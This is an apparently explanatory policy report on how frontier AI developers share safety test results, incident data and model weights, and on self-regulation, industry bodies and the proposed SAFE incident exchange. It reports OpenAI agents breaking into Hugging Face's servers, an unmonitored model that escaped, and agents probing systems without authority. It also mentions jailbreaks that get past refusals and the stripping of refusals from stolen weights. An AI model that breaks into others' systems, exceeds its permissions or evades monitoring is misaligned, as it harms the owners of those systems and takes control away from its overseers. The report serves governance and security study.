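# Sharing safety evaluation results, incident data and model weights among AI developers, affiliates and cloud providers

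## What is shared, with whom, and what can go wrong

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability available at the time. As they build and sell these models, they share three kinds of sensitive material with other organisations: safety test results, incident reports and copies of the models themselves. They share some of it because a law requires it, some by choice, and much of it because many developers rent the computers their models run on. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should write the rules for this sharing and who should check that companies follow them.

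### The materials and the recipients

An evaluation result records a test of what a model can do or tends to do, including the method, the scores and the transcripts of the model's answers. For example, a developer testing whether its model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus would have a list of questions, the model's answers and a specialist's marks for each answer.

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or a failure of its safeguards or security, caused harm or unauthorised access. In 2026, according to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, agents built by OpenAI (AI systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm, such as a break-in that an alarm stopped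 in time.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. To answer a question, the model turns the text into numbers, then uses the weights to multiply and add them many times over. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. At two bytes per number, a common format, a trillion weights take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who copies the weights and knows how the model's calculations are arranged can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's safeguards.

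Five kinds of organisation receive these materials: affiliates, cloud providers, external evaluators, rival developers and public authorities. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Cloud providers own the data centres and machines on which a developer trains or runs its models. External evaluators test those models. Anthropic is giving the staff of one evaluator, the nonprofit METR, what it calls employee-like access.

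As a rule of thumb, hosts and affiliates handle weights, evaluators get access and test results, and rivals and authorities get information. In October 2023 OpenAI said that it gave the weights of its proprietary, unreleased models only to Microsoft, its technology partner. Other outsiders could use its most capable models only through an API, which takes requests and returns answers without giving out the weights, VentureBeat reported. The number of hosts has grown since then, and Anthropic now offers its Claude models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

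### Why one model exists in many copies

Training and running a model place different demands on machines. Engineers call the running of a finished model inference, and every answer uses the weights, so each group of chips that answers requests needs its own copy. One group can handle only so many requests at once. A developer with millions of users therefore loads the same file onto a great many groups, and puts some of them near distant customers so that replies arrive faster. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it used more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and that a new agreement with Amazon would expand inference in Asia and Europe. (A million chips does not mean a million copies, since a large model spreads over many chips.)

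*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model runs, argues that spreading inference across rented chips, shared data centres and many regions gives a thief many targets, and breaching one is enough. The thief also has plenty of time, because the weights stay unchanged over millions of requests.

A developer can encrypt model weights in storage and in transit, but the chip normally has to compute on the decrypted values. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that they were not yet mature enough for inference at the necessary scale and speed. The weights therefore normally stay decrypted in the machine's memory while the model runs, and someone with enough control over the machine may be able to read them there. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and lets a remote party check what software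 is running. It aims to prevent even the machine's owner from reading the weights, but it does not protect a backup carelessly stored elsewhere.

Developers could also keep fewer copies of the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses confining weights to the data centre that trained the model and perhaps a few others, so that outsiders could monitor all use of the model. The commercial trend is towards spreading weights across more data centres, and a developer that restricted its copies while its competitors did not would give up capacity that they keep.

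### Different materials, different rules

The lessons of an incident become more useful as more developers learn them. If a certain phrasing defeats one company's safeguards, it may well defeat a competitor's, and a warning is easy to pass on. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) similarly argues that accounts of failures show how and where protective measures break down, and that developers who hear of a new capability elsewhere can revise their own safety frameworks. These are the published rules by which a developer assesses and limits severe risks. Companies have a reason to keep quiet, since reporting an incident may lead to embarrassment or lawsuits. But sharing the lesson does not make it less useful, at least once someone has fixed the flaw.

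Each transfer of model weights creates another place from which someone can steal them, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and *AI Security Priorities* points out that the results of that training often lie in the weights themselves. Anyone who holds the weights can alter them to remove the refusals. Filters that screen requests, staff who watch for misuse and the power to ban an account stay with the developer. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that once a person has the weights, the safeguards are "effectively meaningless".

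People disagree about whether spreading weights does more harm than good. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that openly published weights strengthen defenders. For example, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the break-in because the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus wrongly flagged its work as an attack. The argument for restricting weights is therefore strongest for the most capable closed models, where a single theft could do severe harm, and weaker for models whose capabilities are already widely available.

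Those closed models are hard to guard. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a study by the security company's chief executive and the research organisation RAND. The study lists 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and defines five levels of security. The Financial Times has since reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* explains that this level can deter criminals but may not stop a state. The Financial Times report relies on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, but a former White House security official, Brianna Rosen, gave the same assessment under her own name. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's filing for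 its stock market listing names as threats state-sponsored hackers, its own insiders and job applicants who might use false identities.

Sharing evaluation results can do good or harm, and often a single document can do both. If a model gives real help with a biological weapon, other developers and authorities need to know, and the test method lets them check other models for the same ability. But the transcript that proves the finding may contain the help itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, acknowledges this problem in its *Progress Update*, where it says it wants to circulate material that would benefit safety work generally but is too sensitive to publish. A sensible rule for sharing evaluation results would probably have to treat the score, the method and the transcript separately.

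### Sharing, reporting and response

The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have had a voluntary sharing agreement since March 2025. In May 2026 the Forum published the brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which argues that people use the three terms in its title interchangeably and build poor systems as a result. The Forum distinguishes the terms as follows.

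| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety and security | Containment and repair |
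| Actors | Industry, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Information sharing depends on trust, because companies will say less if they expect a fine or a lawsuit to follow. Incident reporting depends on a threshold that defines which events count. The Forum would leave most near misses below that threshold and let companies discuss them through voluntary channels. It fears that a broad legal duty would bury serious reports under trivial ones and discourage early warnings. Incident response needs people and rehearsed procedures, which a duty to report does not by itself create.

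The distinctions are useful, but the Frontier Model Forum's members are also the companies that a reporting law would bind, so they have an interest in a narrow definition of a reportable event. In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology two days after the brief, the Forum said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The scheme covers information about models, so it leaves out the transfer of weights, which gives the recipient a copy of the model itself.

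### The route of one model

Suppose that an invented American developer, Tarn, rents its machines from an invented cloud provider, Halyard.

Tarn trains its new model for four months at Halyard's data centre in Oregon. The training software saves a copy of the weights every few hours so that a crash does not mean starting over, and by the end there are dozens of copies on disks that Halyard owns. Halyard has no right to open them, but a thief could still steal the weights from one forgotten backup with a weak password.

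Tarn then tests the model and finds that it gives competent advice on growing a dangerous virus. Tarn lets an external evaluator use the model through an API and hands over its own test results. The evaluator confirms the finding and discovers a phrasing that gets past the model's refusals. The evaluator now holds transcripts that would be useful to a criminal, so its computers need protecting too. Tarn could just as easily have withheld the worst results, or forbidden the evaluator by contract to publish, and then nobody outside would have learned how serious the problem was. Tarn responds to the finding by adding a filter, a separate program that screens questions about biology.

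Next Tarn sends the weights to its Japanese subsidiary, an affiliate that will run the service for customers in Asia. Head office considers the virus result too sensitive to share. The engineers in Japan therefore do not know why the filter is there, and they are tempted to switch it off when customers complain of slow replies. The danger here comes from sharing the model without the evaluation result.

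The subsidiary rents space in Halyard's data centre near Osaka. The weights arrive encrypted, and the machines fetch a key, decrypt the file and load it into memory. Cloud companies typically keep administrative controls, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an operator can use them to duplicate a customer's service or change its security settings. Halyard's administrators have no reason to look at the weights, but a bribed administrator could use those controls to copy them.

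Six weeks later, someone using a Halyard contractor's account tries and fails to copy a machine's memory, and Tarn's monitoring detects the attempt. Tarn and Halyard close the account and replace the keys within hours, which is incident response. Tarn may also warn other developers that rent from Halyard, which is information sharing. Whether it must notify an authority depends on whether US or Japanese law covers failed attempts. A hurried report may give the wrong cause, and a warning that leaks before Halyard has fixed the weakness would show other thieves the method. If Tarn tells nobody for fear of bad publicity, the next developer to rent those machines will start out as exposed as Tarn was.

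### Hosts that are also investors and rivals

Halyard only rents out machines, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft can each be a developer's host, investor and rival at once. Anthropic calls them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" in its listing documents, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Sales of Claude through the three clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity.

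Amazon holds an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic, and Google holds 6.6% or more, according to Bloomberg calculations carried by the Hindustan Times. Microsoft agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic when Anthropic pledged to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing power, as Quartz (2026) reported. All three investors also develop models that compete with Anthropic's. Early in 2026, Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, according to The Decoder.

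These ties do not make Amazon an affiliate of Anthropic. Amazon's shares in the company carry no votes, and it has no board seat or observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Google DeepMind and Google's cloud business, by contrast, belong to one corporate group. A rule that covered only transfers between affiliates would therefore not apply to the Amazon data centres that run Claude. Banning the transfer of weights to any rival would exclude all three of the big clouds on which Anthropic sells.

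A cloud company that both invests in a developer and competes with it has mixed incentives. As an investor, it loses money if the developer's weights are stolen, so it has a reason to guard them well. As a competitor, it would gain from reading the developer's unpublished test results. In the filing, Anthropic worries that the cloud companies can see its prices and contract terms and might favour their own models. That is a commercial concern, not evidence that any host has looked at weights it should not see. Still, because of these mixed incentives, a developer deciding what to send has to consider not only what kind of company the recipient is, but also which part of that company will read the material and what stops the rest from doing so.

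There are three main views on who should set the rules and check compliance. The first is that developers should write and enforce their own rules, because they know their models best and can revise the rules as fast as the models change. The second is that developers should rely on industry bodies and mutual testing, because competitors face the same threats and will speak more frankly to each other than to a regulator. The third is that the law should require reports and outside checks, because a company has too much to gain from judging its own conduct favourably.

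## The case for rules that developers write and enforce themselves

A developer knows things about its model that outsiders can't easily learn. It has the training records, the failed experiments and the versions it never released. Outside testers may see only an API, which Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments (2026) describes as the usual arrangement. Some of the danger comes before release, when employees use a new model for their own work and no customer or regulator has seen it.

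Developers can also change their rules quickly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. By then it had made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It had also paused training for two weeks, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by November it had rebuilt its research systems to cut off internet access for the machines that train its models. Few legislatures could have introduced a new rule within five weeks of an incident. But The Next Web also reported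 that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, so the episode is stronger evidence that developers fix their rules quickly than that they write good rules in the first place.

A developer that enforces its own rules can also keep security details among a few employees, whereas every outside inspector who needs those details is one more person who could leak them. For example, the security measures that Anthropic (2026) lists in the public log of its safety policy include decoys, such as fake model weights, that reveal an intruder who touches them. A decoy works only while thieves don't know which copy is fake.

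Finally, developers have reasons of their own to behave well. A company that has paid to train a frontier model doesn't want it stolen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds a reputational reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others to match it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a candidate might praise the practice merely to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

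I think these incentives are much stronger for some materials than for others, and the difference matters for the whole argument.

A developer whose weights are stolen loses its own property, so it has good reason to pay for security, although perhaps not as much as the public would want, since the victims of a misused model bear most of the harm. A developer that warns a rival about a flaw gives away useful information and may embarrass itself. Developers' own rules should therefore work best for protecting weights and worst for sharing bad test results and incident data.

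### How Anthropic's policy works

The most developed set of such rules is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

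Anthropic names four developments that call for stronger safeguards. Two concern models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, one concerns models that might sabotage the work people trust them with, and one concerns models that could automate AI research. For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

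The main instrument is the risk report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as they stood on a date Anthropic chooses, no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every model available to the public on that date. It also covers models used only inside the company if Anthropic decides that they pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If a much more capable model comes out between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of it.

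Anthropic's specialists draft the assessment. For each threat, they describe what the models can do, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains, then judge whether the benefits justify that risk. Colleagues look for weak points in the reasoning, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development can continue.

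Their decision goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The board and the Trust normally only receive the report, but they have to approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway.

Anthropic removes some passages before publication. It may do so to obey the law, protect trade secrets or personal privacy, or keep dangerous information from the public. It must disclose that each cut exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so a sizeable group can notice if the public version misleads. Until July 2026 the full text went to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic explained that some facts were both important to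 the assessment and too sensitive to spread through a growing company. The worry about leaks is reasonable, but Anthropic does not specify how it chooses the 200, and they will make up a smaller share of staff as the company grows.

An outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the cuts are so large that a reader of the public version couldn't judge whether to agree with it. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers. Neither the reviewers nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, with only the cuts that the law requires, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days.

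The Trust's power is a check on Anthropic's managers because they can't refuse its request for a review. But the review can be private, and a critical reviewer can't stop a release, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make the final decision on the report. Anthropic has gone beyond its minimum requirements by giving METR employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

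To enforce its rules, Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches anonymously and updates the board on those reports every quarter. About once a year, it commissions an outside firm to check whether it followed the procedures. The firm could confirm that a report came out on time and reached 200 people, but it is not asked to judge whether the report was right.

Anthropic also grades itself on a list of public safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways past its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people who find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. To Anthropic's credit, the goal was specific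 enough that Anthropic could have missed it, but the company wrote the goal, ran the comparison and declared success itself.

### What companies promise to tell others

The strength of a sharing rule often depends on its verb. A company that writes "will" can later be found to have broken its promise, while one that writes "aim to" has promised only an effort, and one that writes "may" is free to do nothing. The current Responsible Scaling Policy contains all three.

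| Recipient | What Anthropic would share | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Risk reports, with cuts | Will |
| The public | Reasons for each cut | Aims to |
| The public | Notice of a confirmed breach that affects safety | May |
| Board and Trust | The report, the decision on it and internal criticism | Will |
| External reviewers | The report, with only legally required cuts | Will, if the conditions hold or the Trust asks |
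| Policymakers | The most worrying routes to new biological or chemical weapons, with advice on detection | Will, once models reach that threshold |
| Rival developers | No specific material | No promise |

Anthropic helped to found the Frontier Model Forum and shares information there, but its main safety policy doesn't require it to warn rivals and doesn't set out what a cloud provider must be told about the model it hosts. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as those with companies that distribute Claude, so any such requirements would probably be in agreements that the public can't read. Anthropic does require suppliers that host its data or infrastructure to undergo independent security audits, evidently because it doesn't regard their own assurances as enough.

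OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks dangerous capabilities and commits it in general terms to sharing what it learns. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate sections on reporting serious safety incidents to outsiders and on reporting about models. OpenAI describes this second document as focused on specific regulatory obligations, so its reporting rules are in part a response to law. Even OpenAI's internal checks can be optional, since the company wrote in November 2026 that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group.

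The 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses softer wording. If a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to the public, the company would "aim to" inform the appropriate government authorities. It "may" also consider telling other organisations, so it could comply fully without ever warning a competitor.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

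AI companies have made voluntary promises to share information since at least July 2023, when seven of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights. Nine more companies signed later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published by Jennifer Wang and colleagues in August 2025, scored the public disclosures of all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little above half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

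That last result reflects only what companies had made public. A company with excellent security that it never described would get the same zero as a company with none. The study therefore can't show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that developers have strong reasons to guard them. It does show that outsiders had no way to tell whether the weights were protected, which is a serious weakness in a system that depends on the public trusting the company's word.

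In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would accept or specified when they would pause development. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored about 52%, so companies could have improved substantially by adopting each other's practices. The low scores may partly reflect how young the field is, since nobody can yet calculate the risk from an AI model as engineers can for a bridge.

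Both studies predate large changes. Anthropic introduced its risk reports in February 2026, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August. In September several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is also voluntary, but it includes outside checking, which could address the lack of verifiable evidence that the study of the 2023 commitments found.

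### The author can rewrite the rule

The most serious objection to self-written rules is that a company can change them when they become expensive to follow. Critics' main example is what Anthropic did in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that wording. It also moved security against state-level thieves from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

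Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote that made the old pledge weaker than it looked. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for not correcting people who believed the pledge was firmer than this.

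Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. If it paused and less careful developers carried on, those developers would lead the field and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The world might then be more dangerous than if nobody had paused. The argument is plausible but convenient, because any company in a race can use it to justify staying in.

The other reason is that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Events two weeks before the rewrite show how this could matter. On 10 February Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of junior researchers, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing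 the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, but version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

One can read this as a company abandoning a rule just as it was about to apply, or as replacing a rule that rewarded wishful thinking with one that requires the company to report on risk whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The public record doesn't show which motive weighed more.

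Williams and Freund first viewed the rewrite negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They thought that if Anthropic couldn't build adequate safeguards in time, it would have to pause and fall behind, keep the pledge but use the escape clause, or drop the pledge and explain why. The escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. They therefore preferred the open change, together with the new risk reports, to a promise Anthropic was unlikely to keep.

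They also saw drawbacks to the change. A pause by a leading company would have sent a stronger signal than any report could, and might have pushed governments to act. Other developers might copy the weaker promise without copying the reports. And under the new system, they wrote, Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". The Trust later gained its power to demand reviews, which partly addresses that last complaint.

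Anthropic replaced the pledge with two narrower promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards, and delay if it has to. But if three companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, neither promise applies, and Anthropic could continue without breaking its policy. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

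In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, although no rule required it to. It also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company said that the delay let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. So a developer may accept a significant delay without having pledged to. But Amodei himself had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and nobody outside the company could make it wait longer than 14.

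Smaller changes raise the same difficulty. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. It argued that the shorter deadline led to rushed, poorer tests, which may well be true. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. Each time Anthropic published the change and its reasons, which many companies would not have done. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic may also publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

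Anthropic keeps a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet California's AI safety law and other legal requirements. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's lobbying, that this framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's voluntary policy does cover some of those models. This supports the case for self-regulation in one way, since the company has promised more than it believes the law demands. But the company can also withdraw those extra promises most easily.

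Few people who write these policies claim that the policies are enough. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, hoped governments would treat company practices as a "floor" for regulation, and that the practices would at least be better than nothing if governments did not act. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must prove their models safe and whether the proof is adequate. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

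Improving its own rules also does not give a company the information it needs about its competitors. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its competitors can do and how well they protect their models, and it admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI similarly complained that by pausing training it had accepted a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

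## The case for sharing through industry bodies and mutual testing

Developers' own rules do not fully cover bad test results and incidents. Supporters of industry bodies want to fill this gap with confidential groups whose members offer something in return for the information they receive. Some also want rival companies to test each other's models.

### Why rivals might tell each other more

No developer sees every failure. Suppose six developers each discover ten ways past their own safeguards in a year, no two discover the same one, and half of each company's discoveries also work on everyone else's models. A developer working alone can fix the ten it found. If all six share, each learns of 25 more weaknesses in its own model. Nobody outside the companies knows how many weaknesses their models share, but the number is probably large because developers use similar training methods.

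The case for sharing is stronger for AI agents. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can issue a patch and a public database can give the flaw a number. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that an agent's failures often lie in its behaviour and vary from one run to the next, which leaves nothing to patch. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because breaches make the news but people outside the company running an agent don't hear about it when the agent tests a boundary and fails.

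A confidential group also makes it less risky to disclose a flaw, since the warning should reach neither attackers nor regulators. Competitors who have signed a confidentiality agreement probably have a similar flaw, and they will want to be warned about the next one in return. Some of this sharing happened before any formal agreement existed. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals, the Frontier Model Forum made sure researchers at other member companies knew about them. It did the same with OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models.

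Finally, competitors have the expertise to act on a warning quickly. A safety team that receives a new jailbreak can test it on its own model the same day and start on a fix, while most government offices would first have to find someone who could judge whether it mattered.

These arguments are most convincing for sharing information about flaws and attackers, where every company gains when the others fix the problem. They are weaker for sharing evaluation results, because a developer that says its unreleased model is dangerously good at biology also shows competitors how advanced its research is.

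### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has been responsible for setting up channels for safety information since its launch in July 2023, but its members did not sign their agreement until March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to decide what the agreement should cover and what legal protection they needed.

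The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share who might be responsible, how they attack and what traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

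Incidents are not a separate category. If OpenAI had wanted to warn the other members about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, it could have described the agents' hacking skill as a capability of concern without fully describing what happened.

The agreement also limits how a recipient may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, training models to close known safety gaps, preparing for incidents, designing safety tests, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse and break-ins, and searching the company's own systems for flaws. These limits are meant to reassure a company that its competitors won't use its warning to build a better product.

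That line is hard to enforce. Members are allowed to use shared material to generate synthetic training data for safety, and a model that handles dangerous questions more sensibly is also more pleasant to use. An engineer who hears that a rival's model has a new ability can't forget it when planning next year's research. The Forum's account of the permitted uses doesn't describe how anyone would check that members follow them.

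The Forum has built what it calls a legal and technical architecture for the exchange. The legal part protects intellectual property and aims to keep the companies within competition law, and the technical part lets them send material securely and confidentially. The Forum has published little else about either part.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It said it had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets on dual-use prompts, which are questions that people might ask for either legitimate or harmful reasons. In May it added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" across member companies.

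Outsiders can't check this. The Forum hasn't said how many warnings its members exchanged or which companies sent them, or described any flaw that one member fixed because another warned it. One company may have supplied most of the material. The jailbreak collections may contain discoveries that took months of work, or prompts that anyone could have found online.

Keeping the warnings' contents secret is reasonable, since a published jailbreak helps attackers until every company has fixed it. But the Forum could publish each year how many warnings members sent, how many members sent at least one, and how long recipients typically took to act. The public would learn whether the agreement was in regular use, and almost nothing in those figures would help an attacker.

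### An exchange for reports about agents

Six developers can share only what they notice, and thousands of other companies now run agents built on their models. On 4 August 2026, members of a new coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed a wider scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* reports that the alliance had formed a week earlier with about two dozen members and already had more than 120. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face, one of which was a recent victim, led the drafting. The members also include large users of software, such as Visa and BlackRock.

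Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report, including an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authority to do so. Members would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including the agent's instructions, the tools it used, and its permissions and passwords.

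The draft requires a company to report an incident even if the agent's belief that it was in a simulation may explain what happened. An agent might easily believe this during a security test that somebody had connected to the internet by mistake.

Cybersecurity Dive and Axios between them give the following timetable.

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
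| 72 hours | Notify customers whose data has credibly been exposed |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

By the early deadlines, a company has to report only facts it is likely to have, and the explanation can come later. This partly addresses one of the Forum's concerns, that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports when companies are expected to know the root cause already. The 30-day report is the weakest entry in the table because a member could delay it or leave things out for security, legal or investigative reasons, and at least one of those would apply to almost any serious incident.

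SAFE's staff would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls against them. They might also publish tests and detection rules that other organisations could use directly. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which announced the draft, promises independent governance, with no single vendor or part of the industry controlling the findings. Government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers". In early September the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still described SAFE as a draft open for comment.

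The proposal is modeled on aviation. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA has no power to punish them. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, used the system after he misheard an instruction and flew through a corner of restricted airspace. He writes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that it protected his identity and gave him limited immunity for the violation.

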